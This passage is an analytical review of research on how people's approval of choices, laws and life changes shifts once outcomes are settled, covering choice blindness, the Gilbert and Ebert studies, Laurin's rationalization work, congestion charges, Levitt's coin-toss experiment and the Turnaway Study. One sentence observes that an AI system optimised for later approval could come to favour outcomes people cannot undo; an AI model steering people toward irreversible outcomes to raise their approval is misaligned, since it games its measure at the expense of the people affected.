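Johansson and colleagues tested whether people came to prefer a face just because they had looked at it longer. They openly gave another group the rejected faces to look at for ten seconds. In the second round, these people kept to their original choice 78.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% in a parallel group who had received the rejected face through the trick. The belief that they had chosen the face seems to explain much of the difference. The experiment also avoids the sorting problem, because the experimenter decided which face each person would defend.

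This is close to a direct version of the opposite-outcome test. People received the option they had not picked and often gave reasons for liking it. Their first preference still had some influence, since they returned to it in more than half of the swapped cases. The stakes were also low, and people saw each pair for only four seconds.

### What a written record can correct

Someone who says she is glad she took one flat over another may remember the flat she took as better than it was, or the other as worse. A description of both flats from before the decision is better evidence than her memory of how they compared then. It would show which one had the sunny kitchen, for example, but not how life in the other flat would have turned out, and it would not undo a change in what she cares about.

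The record has to cover the options' features, because a note of the choice alone does not help much. In Henkel and Mather's second experiment, students who were correctly reminded of what they had chosen still showed the bias. They matched only about 60% of the features they recognised to the right option, when guessing would have got half right. The landlord's original listings would be safer than the tenant's own list of pros and cons, which she may have written when she was already leaning towards one flat and interpreting the facts to favour it.

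Who keeps the record also matters, because an altered record can change what a person remembers. *Self-delivered misinformation* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly altered people's answers to a questionnaire. When people didn't notice a change, their answer on a later memory questionnaire had moved in the direction of the alteration 68% of the time. For statements the researchers had left alone, people gave a different answer only 19% of the time. Once their memory has changed, people can't use it to detect the alteration.

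How much a record would add after years is uncertain. The longest delay in these misattribution experiments was a week, and the choices were mostly imaginary. Mather and colleagues expect people to remember important decisions in more detail, which would shrink the bias by leaving less room for guessing. But they also expect people to want more strongly to have been right about those decisions, which would increase it.

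### When an adviser makes the choice

Benney and Henkel's result matters most for people who choose on someone else's behalf, such as financial advisers and doctors. Suppose an adviser puts a client's savings into one of two funds and tells her that it suits her circumstances. If she believes this, she may later remember that fund as having had the lower fees, even if the other one did. She would probably have remembered the other fund more favorably if the adviser had picked it and given the same explanation. Her approval of the choice then partly reflects her trust in the adviser, so it is weak evidence that the adviser deserved that trust.

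The bias also makes it harder to compare advisers. Two advisers who choose equally well could earn different levels of approval because only one tells clients that the choice was made with them in mind. In the earlier model, this means their clients' acceptance shifts are unequal, which can reverse a ranking. This goes beyond what Benney and Henkel tested, which was memory of a restaurant's features after half an hour, not the experience of living with an investment. A client who distrusts her adviser may not show the bias, because she has no reason to assume that the fund she got was the better one.

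The adviser's memory is not an independent check, because the adviser made the choice and is open to the same bias. If adviser and client both remember that the rejected fund charged more, they may both have inferred it from the decision to reject that fund. The two funds' fee schedules from that year would show which one charged more.

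## Approval of choices and laws that have become final

The economist Adam Smith wrote in 1759 that people sooner or later accommodate themselves to whatever becomes their permanent situation. If so, a tenant who signs a three-year lease might grow fonder of her flat than a tenant who can leave an identical one with a month's notice. Psychologists have since tested the idea with photographs and posters, and also with speed limits, smoking bans and presidents, which participants had little or no say in.

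### Giving up one of two photographs

For *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) ran a photography course for 64 Harvard undergraduates, who believed the study was about teaching methods. Each student photographed twelve things that mattered to them at Harvard, printed two of the pictures in a darkroom, and rated on a 17-point scale how much they preferred one print to the other. The experimenter then asked them to give up one print, supposedly for the project's files in England.

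Some students heard that the print would be sent off right away and they could never exchange it. Others had a few days to change their minds, and the experimenter promised to phone before posting anything. In each group, some students predicted how they would feel about the two prints four days later. The rest reported how they actually felt, on average about three days and eleven days after the darkroom session.

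The students who predicted their feelings expected that being able to swap would make no difference. But students who could not swap came to prefer the print they had kept more strongly than students who could swap did (p = 0.03). Only one student swapped.

The difference remained after the offer to swap expired. By the later survey, nobody had been able to swap for at least four days, yet the ratings had hardly changed since the earlier survey. Measured against the original ratings, the difference now narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). So people may not come to like a choice that becomes final later as much as one that was final from the start, at least not within a few days.

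These results come from only 25 students, 13 who could not swap their print and 12 who could. Gilbert and Ebert had excluded several who answered too late and the one who swapped. Excluding her probably did not help their case, since someone who returns a print presumably likes it less. A more serious problem is that students knew before choosing whether the choice was final, so those who could not swap may have chosen more carefully.

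A second experiment removed this problem. Sixty students ranked nine art posters and chose between their third and fourth favourites. The experimenter told them whether they could swap within the next month only after they had chosen. This order also avoids the sorting problem in the free-choice experiment. All the students chose in the same way before they were randomly assigned to be able to swap or not, so any hidden liking for the chosen poster should have been about equal in the two groups.

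Half of these students then spent fifteen minutes writing about the posters and ranked them again. Those with a final choice moved their poster up by 0.71 places on average, while those who could swap showed no reliable change. The other half predicted their later rankings and again expected no effect. The difference between final and swappable choices was only just significant (p = 0.05), and the sample was again small (29 people).

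Gilbert and Ebert then described the poster experiment to 89 other students and asked which version they would rather take part in. Of these students, 66.3% picked the version that allowed swapping, in which people had ended up less satisfied, and 84.3% thought the average student would pick it too.

People seem unable to correct for this shift because they don't know about it. The students in the photography course did not notice it even while it was happening. When asked whether they were glad to be in their own group or wished they were in the other, students who could swap and students who could not gave nearly the same answer.

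It can still be sensible to want the option of changing a choice. Gilbert and Ebert point out that someone who has to pick a job or a place to live without knowing much about it can gain a lot from being able to reconsider. A student choosing between two photographs she took herself has much less left to find out.

### Why an open choice is harder to like

Dissonance theory can explain this result, but Gilbert and Ebert note that it could also have explained the opposite. A student who could have swapped her print but kept it has in effect chosen it twice. If free choice makes people justify what they did, she should have liked her print more than a student who could not swap.

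Bullens and colleagues later looked for a more specific cause in *Keeping One's Options Open* (2011). They found that thoughts related to a decision came to mind more readily while people could still change it. In a second experiment, making a reversible choice reduced people's working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, and increased their regret. The reduction in working memory statistically helped to explain the regret. They suggest that people keep thinking about the options while a choice is still open.

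The photography students do not quite fit this account. Those who could swap their prints reported thinking about them about as much as those who could not (5.45 and 5.25 on a 9-point scale). The students may have misjudged what had been on their minds. It may also be that what people think about a choice matters more than how much they think about it.

Bullens and colleagues examined the content of these thoughts in *Reversible Decisions* (2013). After a final choice, people more easily thought of the good points of the chosen option and the bad points of the rejected one. After a reversible choice, they tended to think more easily of the chosen option's bad points and the rejected option's good points. For example, a tenant with a long lease might think of her sunny kitchen, while a tenant who can leave might notice the street noise and remember the garden at the place she turned down.

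Approval of a choice can be biased whether the choice is final or reversible. Finality can raise approval, but someone who can still leave has a practical reason to look for faults and may give them too much weight. In the poster experiment, the students who could swap ranked their poster about where they had before, so the shift seems to have come mainly from finality. Other experiments could find both effects.

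The shift also differs between people. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Decisions Satisfy, and When They Upset* describes a 2015 study by Rebecca Shiner, who used the same poster procedure. She first gave students a questionnaire to separate "maximizers", who search hard for the best option, from "satisficers", who settle sooner. Satisficers were more satisfied with their poster when the choice was final, but maximizers were happier when they could still change it.

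Shiner's study is the closest to a replication of the poster experiment, and it supports the original result for only one kind of person. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the photography course experiment. Gilbert and Ebert tested few people, so I would treat the direction of their effect as plausible and its size as unknown.

When Shiner described the two versions to another group of students, most of them, especially maximizers, preferred the reversible one. But some of the most extreme maximizers preferred a final choice as a way to cope with their anxiety about deciding. They seem to have recognized, as Gilbert and Ebert's students had not, that a final choice could suit them better.

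### Restrictions that might still fail

An owner who comes to like her poster more may be defending her own judgement. A single voter hardly affects an election result or a new law, so people don't have to defend their judgement about these in the same way. If approval still rises as these outcomes become settled, pride in one's own choices can't fully explain it.

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, surveyed 288 Democrats, Republicans and nonpartisans just before the 2000 American presidential election. They led respondents to different beliefs about whether George W. Bush or Al Gore was likely to win, then asked how desirable each result would be. Democrats and Republicans rated a candidate as more desirable when his victory looked more likely, even if they opposed him.

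In a second study, 203 students rated a rise or cut in tuition fees whose likelihood varied. Kay and colleagues again found that people who cared about the outcome thought better of it as it became more likely, whether or not it favoured them. People with little stake did not adjust their views. None of these events had happened yet, so nobody could have learned from experience that a Gore presidency or a fee rise was better than expected.

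Research on what psychologists call reactance found the opposite. People often want an option more when someone takes it away. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people rationalize a restriction they regard as certain and resent one that might still fail.

In the first study, 76 students read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing else. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would.

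Students who thought the law was certain were more favourable to lower limits than students who had read only the experts' view, while those who thought it was only probable were less favourable. Only students who drove often showed these effects. Their standardised coefficients, which measure how strongly each announcement changed attitudes, were 0.41 for the certain law and −0.40 for the probable one.

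These results could also arise if readers reasonably inferred that a law certain to pass is a good one, since it may seem to have no opponents. The second study tested this explanation by telling 258 Americans about a ban on using a phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. Such an inference should affect views of both bans, but only participants who read about the American ban adjusted their views. They attached less importance to using a phone while driving if the ban was certain, and more if it was not. A ban with only a small chance of failing provoked about as much resistance as one with a reasonable chance of failing.

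The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the paper's p-values suggest. Laurin and colleagues appear to have tested differences between two groups with the formula for comparing four groups. With the two-group formula, Americans facing a ban that was certain differ from those who read of no ban at p ≈ 0.06, and those facing a very likely ban differ at p ≈ 0.10. Neither difference is significant at the usual threshold. The comparisons between the American and Indian versions remain significant, and they rule out the innocent explanation.

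The two papers are also hard to reconcile. Kay and colleagues found that approval rose as an outcome became more likely, even before it was certain. In the study of phone bans, people resisted even a ban that was very likely. A ban takes something specific away from people, while an election result does not, but this may not explain the difference. A fee rise also takes something away, and students in the earlier study viewed it more favorably as it became more likely. Perhaps people thought about resisting the ban because officials still had to vote on it.

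### The week a law takes effect

*Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) reports three field studies in which approval of an expected event increased further when the event actually happened. This suggests that certainty is not the only cause, because if it were, approval would stop rising once everyone knew that a law was coming.

A survey in San Francisco recruited people through Facebook advertisements around the start of a ban on selling plastic water bottles. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that people who answered on the Tuesday after the ban began viewed it more favourably than those who answered on the Tuesday before. The two groups were different people, so the later one could have favoured the ban more even before it began.

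The next study followed 248 smokers in Ontario over time. Participants reported how much of their smoking they did in various places, including parks and restaurant patios, where a new law was about to forbid it. Those who answered the follow-up survey just before the law took effect gave much the same figures as they had the first time. Those who answered just after it took effect said that less of their smoking had been in the forbidden places than they had first reported.

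Laurin suggests that smokers revised their memories to make the law seem less of a loss. This would resemble choice-supportive memory, except that the smokers had not chosen the ban. They may also have been reluctant to admit to a habit that had just become illegal. In either case, a city that surveyed smokers after the ban would underestimate how much they had lost because of it.

The third study had the strongest design. Laurin registered the analysis in advance and surveyed a nationally representative sample of 621 Americans in December 2016, again in the week before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, and again within three days after it. Attitudes to his presidency were more favourable after the inauguration, even among people who had wanted another candidate and people who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony. The change did not depend on whether people said they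 had recently learned something that altered their opinion of him.

This study is valuable because the interval was so short. Three days of a presidency provide very little evidence about how all four years will go, so new information alone should hardly have changed people's attitudes. People also reported that the presidency felt more real to them once it had begun, and this increase seemed to account for the change in attitude. However, an inauguration brings speeches about unity and a great deal of television coverage, which might raise approval for a week without people reconciling themselves to the new president.

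People may also approve of a choice or law partly because it is already in place. In *The Existence Bias* (2009), Scott Eidelman, Christian Crandall and a colleague reported that people treat something's existence as a sign that it is good, and rate an existing state of affairs above an alternative. This requires no discomfort and no threat to anyone's freedom. The rule of thumb has some basis, since bad arrangements sometimes get replaced, but it would also raise approval of the opposite arrangement if that were in place.

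Not everyone comes to approve of a settled result. Republicans became less likely to see the 2020 American election as legitimate as evidence accumulated that Joe Biden had won, according to research that PsyPost describes. Legitimacy is not the same as desirability, so this does not directly contradict the study of Bush and Gore. But it suggests that people can also deal with an unwelcome outcome by denying that it is final, for instance because they believe that the courts or a recount may overturn it.

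### Support for congestion charges

Support for a congestion charge, a fee for driving into a busy part of a city, often rises after the charge begins. Rationalization or learning could explain this. The fee is obvious from the start, but benefits such as faster journeys and quieter streets are hard to picture until the charge is running. People start to see these benefits just as the charge becomes part of normal life, so it is hard to separate the two explanations.

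When New York was planning to introduce a congestion charge in 2021, the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* predicted from Laurin's studies that motorists would view it somewhat more favorably once it started, regardless of how it affected their commutes. The claim that the effect on commutes wouldn't matter is controversial. If support rises only where traffic improves, later approval is at least partly a response to the improvement.

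Stockholm provides good evidence for learning. The city tried a congestion charge for the first seven months of 2006, and traffic across the charging boundary fell by about a fifth. The city then switched the charge off and held a referendum that September. Most residents had opposed the charge before the trial, but a narrow majority of the city's voters supported it in the referendum, and it returned permanently in 2007.

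This trial fits poorly with the idea that people come to accept only what they cannot change. Everyone knew that it would end in July and that voters would then vote on the charge. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons count a restriction as less than absolute if it is temporary or if opponents might get it repealed, so by their account Stockholm's drivers should have resented the charge more. Laurin's later work fits better, because a charge that people pay every morning is real even if it is temporary. The simple explanation that residents saw the queues shrink also fits better.

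Gothenburg introduced its congestion charge in January 2013, and support rose there too. Maria Börjesson, Jonas Eliasson and Carl Hamilton investigated why in *Why Experience Changes Attitudes to Congestion Pricing* (2016), using postal surveys from before and after the charge began. They concluded that little of the increase came from residents believing the benefits were larger or the costs smaller than they had expected, and that the main cause was status quo bias, a tendency to favour the existing arrangement.

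Asking about beliefs as well as support is the right way to separate the two explanations. If residents had learned that the charge worked better than they thought, their estimates of its effects should have changed along with their support. But status quo bias is largely inferred from the change in support that other, measurable explanations don't account for. If a resident supports the charge because her street is calmer, and no survey question covers this, her answers would add to the apparent bias.

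Gothenburg also shows that the shift can be too small to win a vote. Opposition was weaker than before the charge began, but a majority still voted against it in an advisory referendum in September 2014, after paying it for 20 months. The city kept the charge anyway.

New York's governor paused the state's planned congestion charge in June 2024, just before it was due to start. It began in January 2025, and the federal government moved to end it the following month, so the charge was in effect but far from certain to last. In a Siena College poll that March, more New York City voters wanted to keep the charge than to end it, but statewide more voters wanted to end it.

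That poll fits both readings. City residents could best see what the charge did to traffic, but it was also part of their daily lives, and that is when Laurin expects people to rationalize. To tell the two readings apart, a pollster could ask the same drivers how long their journeys take before and after the charge starts, and compare the answers with traffic records. If drivers came to support the charge even though they knew their own trips were no faster and saw no benefit to anyone else, that would be good evidence of an acceptance shift. The opposite-outcome test would also require checking whether people grew fonder of free roads in cities that planned a charge and then dropped it.

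### When finality raises approval

In the earlier model, finality is an unequal shift. Suppose the two identical flats are worth 4 each, and the long lease adds 2 points of approval while the short one adds none. The tenant who can't leave then scores the flat at 6, above the pass mark of 5, while the other tenant scores it at 4. The 6 is also higher than the score of a better flat, worth 5, that a tenant can leave at a month's notice.

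An AI system optimised for later approval could come to favour outcomes that people cannot undo. Similarly, a landlord whose bonus depended on his tenants' approval could increase his bonus by removing the break clauses from their contracts.

Someone might reply that the 2 points are real, since a tenant who enjoys her kitchen more is better off, whatever caused the enjoyment. Gilbert and Ebert similarly write that an apple tastes sweeter once it is irrevocably yours. I accept this as a reason to stop reconsidering a close choice. But her approval isn't evidence that she picked the right flat, because the other flat on the same lease would have gained just as much. Her present enjoyment also doesn't reflect the loss of her chance to move if the neighbours turn out to be impossible.

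People's views appear to change little when a decision that barely affects them becomes final. Students who seldom drove did not become more favorable to lower speed limits, and Americans did not adjust their views to a ban in India. This is a problem for a later-approval criterion, because the people affected are the ones whose approval counts, and their approval is also the most likely to shift. Bystanders' judgments may be more stable, although bystanders know less about what it is like to live with the outcome.

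Rationalization can also fail among people strongly affected by the outcome. Shiner's maximizers liked their posters less when they were stuck with them. Laurin and colleagues doubt that people would rationalize a restriction that was sudden or abhorrent enough, such as a government announcing that it will arrange all marriages from now on. Awareness may also offer some protection. *Rationalization*, from Laurin's UBC Magic Lab, explains that people find it harder to rationalize when they can catch themselves doing it. Asking survey respondents whether they believe they could still undo the outcome might prompt them to notice that they are rationalizing, and would at least let the analyst compare those who feel stuck with those who don't.

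Whether people believe they can escape a system may affect their approval of it more than whether they actually can. Laurin and colleagues, writing during the Middle Eastern uprisings that began in 2010, suggested that citizens rationalize the acts of a regime that seems permanent and turn against it after seeing similar regimes fall. This was speculation, and it would be hard to test. If they are right, a government could lose its people's approval because of events in a neighbouring country, even if it treated them no differently than before.

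## Major life changes decided by a coin toss

Everyone in Stockholm lived under the same congestion charge, so researchers had no similar residents without it for comparison. Private decisions do allow a comparison, such as between people who leave a job and people who stay, but the two groups differ from the start. If the leavers are happier six months later, perhaps they left because they had better offers.

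The economist Steven Levitt avoided this problem by finding people who would let a coin toss influence their decision. He described the experiment in a working paper, *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016). The journal version (Levitt, 2020), printed in 2021, adds results on whether people thought they had made the right decision. It is the strongest direct evidence for the tracking reading.

### The website

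In January 2013 Levitt opened a website for people struggling with a decision. Visitors chose a decision from a menu or wrote their own. They rated their happiness, estimated how likely they were to make the change, and could name a friend or relative for Levitt to survey as well. Then they tossed a simulated coin. Heads meant making the change within two months, and tails meant leaving things as they were for at least that long.

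In about a year the site recorded 22,511 usable tosses. Of these, 2,186 were about quitting a job, 1,686 about breaking up with a partner and 42 about adopting a child. Outside raters scored how much each decision mattered, and Levitt used the scores to class ten decisions as important, including these three. The less important ones included going on a diet, getting a tattoo and growing facial hair.

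Levitt surveyed people two months and six months after the toss. At two months, 63% of those who replied had done what the coin indicated, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For important decisions, the figure was 56%. Across all decisions, only half of the people who got heads had made the change, while three-quarters of those who got tails had not.

### What the coin adds

A simple analysis of the surveys compares people who made a change with people who did not, but this brings back the problem of the better offers. Levitt therefore also compared everyone who got heads with everyone who got tails, whatever they went on to do. The toss assigned people to these groups at random, so on average the groups were alike beforehand.

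The difference between them understates what a change does, because many people ignored the coin. To correct for this, Levitt divided it by the coin's effect on behaviour:

effect of changing = (happiness after heads − happiness after tails) ÷ (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails).

His estimates imply that, six months after tossing the coin for an important decision, people who got heads were about 0.24 points happier on a ten-point scale than people who got tails. Getting heads raised the share who made the change by 11.2 percentage points. If the coin affected happiness only by leading these additional people to change, they must have gained an average of about 2.15 points (0.24 divided by 0.112). Economists call a coin used this way an instrument.

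The table gives both kinds of estimate, with standard errors in brackets for those that use the coin. An estimate at least about twice its standard error is statistically significant. The last three measures are scored 1 for yes, 0 for no and 0.5 for answers in between.

| Measure | Important: simple comparison | Important: using the coin | Less important: simple comparison | Less important: using the coin |
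|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness, two months | 0.78 | 0.55 (0.50) | 0.21 | −0.07 (0.12) |
| Happiness, six months | 1.01 | 2.15 (0.65) | 0.19 | −0.08 (0.19) |
| Made the correct decision, two months | 0.15 | 0.46 (0.09) | 0.19 | 0.29 (0.02) |
| Would decide the same way again, two months | 0.03 | 0.29 (0.08) | 0.11 | 0.22 (0.03) |
| Better off than before the toss, six months | 0.15 | 0.41 (0.11) | 0.08 | 0.09 (0.04) |

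### If acceptance were complete

Among people facing important decisions, those who got heads were more likely than those who got tails to say after two months that they had made the right decision, and they were happier after six months. If people came to terms equally well with whatever happened to them, the two groups would have ended up equally satisfied. Researchers can therefore use later satisfaction to tell two outcomes apart, provided that they compare people whom chance assigned to each outcome.

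This is more striking because the participants had been undecided. According to *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), a press release from the journal's publisher, the conventional theory of choice predicts that people on the margin between two options should on average be equally happy with either. If one option turns out better, they have presumably learned something by living with it that they could not work out beforehand, which is what the tracking reading claims for hindsight.

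Without the coin toss, people's answers would have been far less informative. When people who had faced an important decision were asked whether they would decide the same way again, their scores averaged 0.89 out of 1. Those who had made a change scored only 0.03 higher than those who had not. If a decision counted as a success whenever the person stood by it, most people would have been judged successful whether or not they had made a change.

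### Whether change invites more justification

Random assignment removes an acceptance shift only if the shift is the same size in both groups. Suppose quitting and staying are each worth 5 points, but the shift adds 3 points to quitters' ratings and 1 to stayers'. Quitters would then score 8 and stayers 6, so even a perfectly run coin experiment would show a two-point benefit from quitting when the two choices are equally good.

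There are good reasons to expect a larger shift after a change. Levitt points out that leaving a girlfriend is difficult, so a person may find it hard to admit afterwards that it was a mistake. A change is also often more final. Someone who has resigned usually can't get the job back, while someone who stayed can still resign later. Gilbert and Ebert's students grew fonder of a poster when they could not exchange it, and the same could happen with a resignation.

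The results for less important decisions look like a shift of this kind. People who changed because of the coin were much more likely to think they had decided rightly, but they were no happier. Bad habits are the clearest example. Trying to break one made people more likely to say they had decided correctly and would make the same decision again. Yet among those who said they had tried, friends reported at two months that only 21% had broken the habit. A person might reasonably think the attempt was right even though it failed, and a diet or a tattoo may be too small to affect how people rate their whole lives. Even so, these people's approval did not show that things had gone well.

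People who made an important change already approved of it at two months, when the estimated gain in happiness was still too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They may have foreseen the benefit, or they may have been justifying a drastic step. Levitt did not ask about approval again at six months, so nobody knows whether it lasted. Across all decisions, people who said at two months that they had decided correctly were only slightly happier than others at six months (a correlation of 0.10), though many other things affect happiness.

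The gain in happiness is harder to attribute to self-justification. The survey question was about happiness in general, not the decision, so a person defending a resignation had less reason to inflate the answer. The shifts in the laboratory experiments also appeared within minutes or days, so if self-justification were raising people's happiness, the gain should have been clear by two months. A gain that is clear only at six months makes more sense if people first had to find a new job or get used to living alone. The happiness results therefore support the tracking reading better than the approval results do, although a later-approval criterion would count approval rather than happiness.

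The estimates also assume that the coin affected how people felt only by influencing whether they made the change. People may have felt better simply because they followed the coin, which Levitt lists as a possible distortion but does not report testing. This probably does not explain the approval results, because by two months more of the tails group than of the heads group had followed the coin. If following it were satisfying in itself, the tails group should have been more satisfied.

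### What the friends reported

About 30% of participants named a friend or relative, whose answers Levitt used to check whether participants were exaggerating. At six months he had reports from both the participant and the friend or relative for 323 people who had faced important decisions. Those who had made a change were 1.34 points happier than those who had not by their own ratings, and 1.41 points happier by the ratings of their friends and relatives. At two months the two differences were almost identical.

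This check covers only the simple comparison. When Levitt combined the friends' reports with the coin toss results, the later estimate had a standard error of nearly three points, too large to be informative. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2016) adds that people who have tricked themselves into feeling happy can easily trick those around them. Levitt asked the friends what the participant had done and how happy the participant was, but not whether they thought the decision had been right. He later regretted this omission, which left no outside check on the participants' own answers to that question.

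The friends also helped in studying drop-out, since some of them replied when the participant did not. People tossed the coin about 8,000 times over important decisions, but the six-month analysis of those decisions includes only 2,874 people, partly because the experiment ended before some had received the second survey. According to the friends, 75% of people who had followed the coin answered at six months, compared with 68% of those who had not. Levitt estimates that this difference accounts for a quarter or more of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions at that point. It also means that the heads and tails groups who replied were not quite as alike as the groups who had tossed the coin, and Levitt thinks the resulting error in the happiness estimate could go in either direction.

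A more damaging problem would arise if happy people were especially likely to reply after heads and unhappy people after tails. The friends' reports showed no sign of this for important decisions. Among people whose friends rated them happier than average, 77% replied at six months after heads and 75% after tails. Among the less happy, the figures were 66% and 63%. But each group had only about 100 to 150 people, so a modest bias could have gone undetected, and the heads group was itself only about a quarter of a point happier. Levitt did find this bias at six months for the less important decisions.

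### How large the benefit is, and for whom

A gain of 2.15 points is very large for a ten-point scale, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 3.4. The estimates for single decisions are larger but much less certain. Quitting a job appears to add 5.2 points at six months, and breaking up 2.7. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Randomised experiment* (2018), compares gains of this size to moving from one of the world's least happy countries to one of its happiest. It thinks they are probably overestimates, partly because Levitt tested many decisions and the largest results attract attention.

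The method can produce absurd figures when the coin hardly affects what people do. At two months, people who got heads were only 0.4 percentage points more likely to have moved house than people who got tails. Dividing by such a small number gives an estimated gain from moving of 56 points on a scale that stops at 10. Levitt reports a standard error of 450, so this estimate is clearly too imprecise to use, but the estimate for quitting a job also rests on a small effect of the coin, about 7 percentage points.

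Even if accurate, the estimate applies only to people who changed course because of the coin, roughly one in nine of those facing important decisions. They were volunteers, mostly recruited through *Freakonomics* channels, and tended to be young, male and highly educated. They were also undecided, so someone who is content at work can't learn from their results whether to quit. In the working paper, the six-month gain from important changes was 3.1 points for people earning more than $50,000 a year and 0.6 for people earning less. Both figures are imprecise, but savings would plausibly make it easier to recover from a resignation.

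In the press release, Levitt nevertheless advises people who cannot decide to choose the option that represents a change. Six months of data are not enough to support that as a general rule. The gains might fade as people get used to their new lives, or a new job might have the same faults as the old one. Levitt saw little sign of fading by six months. He doubts he could get reliable answers from the same participants now, because the purpose of the experiment is public.

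A decision can also affect people who never visited the website. Levitt asked participants how happy they were after a break-up, and sometimes asked their friends, but he did not survey the partners they had left.

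## Women denied an abortion and later gladness about a child

Levitt's volunteers could ignore the coin, but a woman who reaches an abortion clinic a few days past its time limit has much less choice. The clinic turns her away and, unless she can find another that will see her, she has the baby.

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) spent five years following women who had been denied an abortion and women who had reached a clinic in time to get one. Their Turnaway Study comes unusually close to an opposite-outcome test for a serious decision. By the end, nearly all the women in both groups approved of how things had gone, and people on each side of the American abortion debate quote the half of this result that supports their position.

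### Just inside and just outside the limit

Between 2008 and 2010 the researchers recruited women at 30 clinics, each with the latest time limit for abortion of any clinic within 150 miles. The limits ran from ten weeks of pregnancy to the end of the second trimester, depending on state law and the clinic's own policy. The researchers recruited three groups: women who were near the limit and had the abortion, women who had passed it and were turned away, and women who had abortions in the first trimester. Rocca, Samari and colleagues report in *Emotions and decision rightness over five years following an abortion* that 956 women gave a first telephone interview about eight days after seeking the abortion. The researchers then called them every six months.

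Unlike Levitt's coin flips, the clinics' limits did not assign women to groups at random, but a woman two days inside a limit is probably much like a woman two days outside it. The limits also varied so much that a pregnancy too advanced for one clinic was early enough for another.

Some of the women clinics turned away had an abortion elsewhere. At one site all but one of them did, and Rocca and colleagues excluded that site from their analysis. The figures on later gladness come from 161 women who gave birth after a denial, so they leave out women who had the determination or money to find another clinic. Those women might have been the most likely to go on wishing for an abortion.

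### Approval on both sides

| | Gave birth after a denial | Had the abortion |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 161 | 667 |
| Question | Do you still wish you could have had the abortion? | Given the situation, was the decision right for you? |
| Approval at one week | 35% (no) | 97.5% (yes) |
| First interview after the birth | 88% | – |
| Around the child's first birthday | 93% | – |
| Five years | 96% | 99.0% |

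The right-hand percentages come from a statistical model that adjusts for drop-out and differences between the women. In the raw answers, about 95% said at every interview that the abortion had been the right decision. The modelled rise from 97.5% to 99.0% could easily be chance (p = 0.25). The Day's *Study*, a newspaper article about the results, reports a rise in approval from 95% to 99%, which combines a raw figure with a modelled one.

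The left-hand percentages come from the study team's 2021 article. Snyder (2024) quotes the relevant paragraph in *The Overlooked Findings of the Turnaway Study*. A week after the denial, 59% of the women still wished they could have had the abortion and 6% did not know. By the first interview after the birth, 11% still wished this and 1% did not know. The two groups combined made up 7% of the women around the first birthday and 4% at five years.

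After a week, the two groups still differed in how much they approved of what had happened. Nearly all the women who had the abortion stood by it, while about two-thirds of those who would go on to give birth wished for one or were unsure. After five years the groups no longer differed, so comparing their approval would have clearly favored having an abortion over being refused one in the first week, but would have favored neither by the end.

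Even in the first week, the women's answers were mixed. According to a 2013 news release from the Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that supports abortion rights, 49% of the women whom clinics turned away felt some relief about it. Among women who had an abortion near the limit, 90% felt some relief and 41% felt some regret. Most women who felt mainly bad about their abortion still thought it was the right choice, so feelings alone are a poor guide to what the women believed.

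The wish for an abortion faded fastest before and just after the birth. In the study team's model, the odds that a woman still wanted an abortion or was unsure fell by almost two-thirds each month. During those months abortion stopped being possible, and the women also met their babies. Finality may account for some of the change, as it seems to have done with Gilbert and Ebert's posters.

The adoption cases suggest that rationalization does not explain everything. A small minority of the 161 women placed the baby for adoption, and they reported more negative emotions about the denial than the others did. The denial was just as final for them, but they were not raising the child. In longer interviews with fifteen of the women, feelings about the denial also improved as the bond with the child grew. There were too few adoptions to reliably separate the effect of rationalization from that of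 the bond, and women who choose adoption may differ in other ways.

### What the denial cost

The researchers also measured outcomes that do not depend on anyone's approval, such as finances. According to Snyder's summary, six months after seeking an abortion, women who had been refused one were more likely than women who had one to be out of work, receive public assistance and live below the federal poverty line.

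Their money troubles were therefore severe at about the time when most of them stopped wishing for the abortion. Their approval didn't reflect their finances, but it may have reflected something that mattered more to them.

Accounts differ on how long the hardship lasted, but they conflict less than they seem to, since a gap can last for years and still close by the fifth year. *The end of Roe v. Wade*, a review of research on abortion and mental health, reports that women were three times more likely to be unemployed four years after a denial, and that lower credit scores and larger debts persisted for years. Snyder emphasises that the groups had similar incomes and employment by the end of the study, and that their debts and credit scores converged after about three years.

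The study also found that the women who had been denied an abortion had worse physical health. According to a book about the study that Snyder quotes, there were no long-term differences between the groups in depression, anxiety, self-esteem or life satisfaction. A question about life satisfaction would therefore not have revealed the physical harm, and neither did the question about the abortion.

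Some of the harm fell on children. *The end of Roe v. Wade* reports that the existing children of women denied an abortion scored lower on development, particularly in expressive language and in looking after themselves. Snyder cites a comparison in which 91% of women who gave birth after a denial bonded normally with their babies, compared with 97% of women who had an abortion and then had a baby later. Most women in both groups bonded normally, but poor bonding was three times as common after a denial. A criterion based only on the mother's later approval takes no account of her older children.

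### Who answered, and which question

Only 37.5% of the eligible women agreed to take part, and 85% of those completed the first interview, so the study began with about a third of eligible women. Rocca and colleagues consider this participation rate normal for a five-year study of a stigmatised subject, and see no reason why the way a woman's feelings would later change should have affected whether she joined. About 71% of those who began were still answering in the last two years. Among the women who had abortions, those who stayed in the study had felt much the same in the first week as those who left.

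Drop-out could have exaggerated the fall in the share of women who still wished for the abortion, but it is unlikely to have caused all of it. If the 161 women left at the same rate, about 114 remained, and the 4% of them who still wished for the abortion were four or five women. Even if all 47 who had left still wished for it, the share would be about a third, half of what it was in the first week.

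A five-year follow-up may also be too short. *The Effects of Abortion Decision Rightness and Decision Type* argues that many women suppress bad feelings about an abortion for years, until an event such as a bereavement or a later birth brings them out. It cites a survey in which 63% of women who had sought counselling after an abortion described such a period, but that sample can't show how common this is among all women who have an abortion. The women who gave birth might also change their minds later, in either direction.

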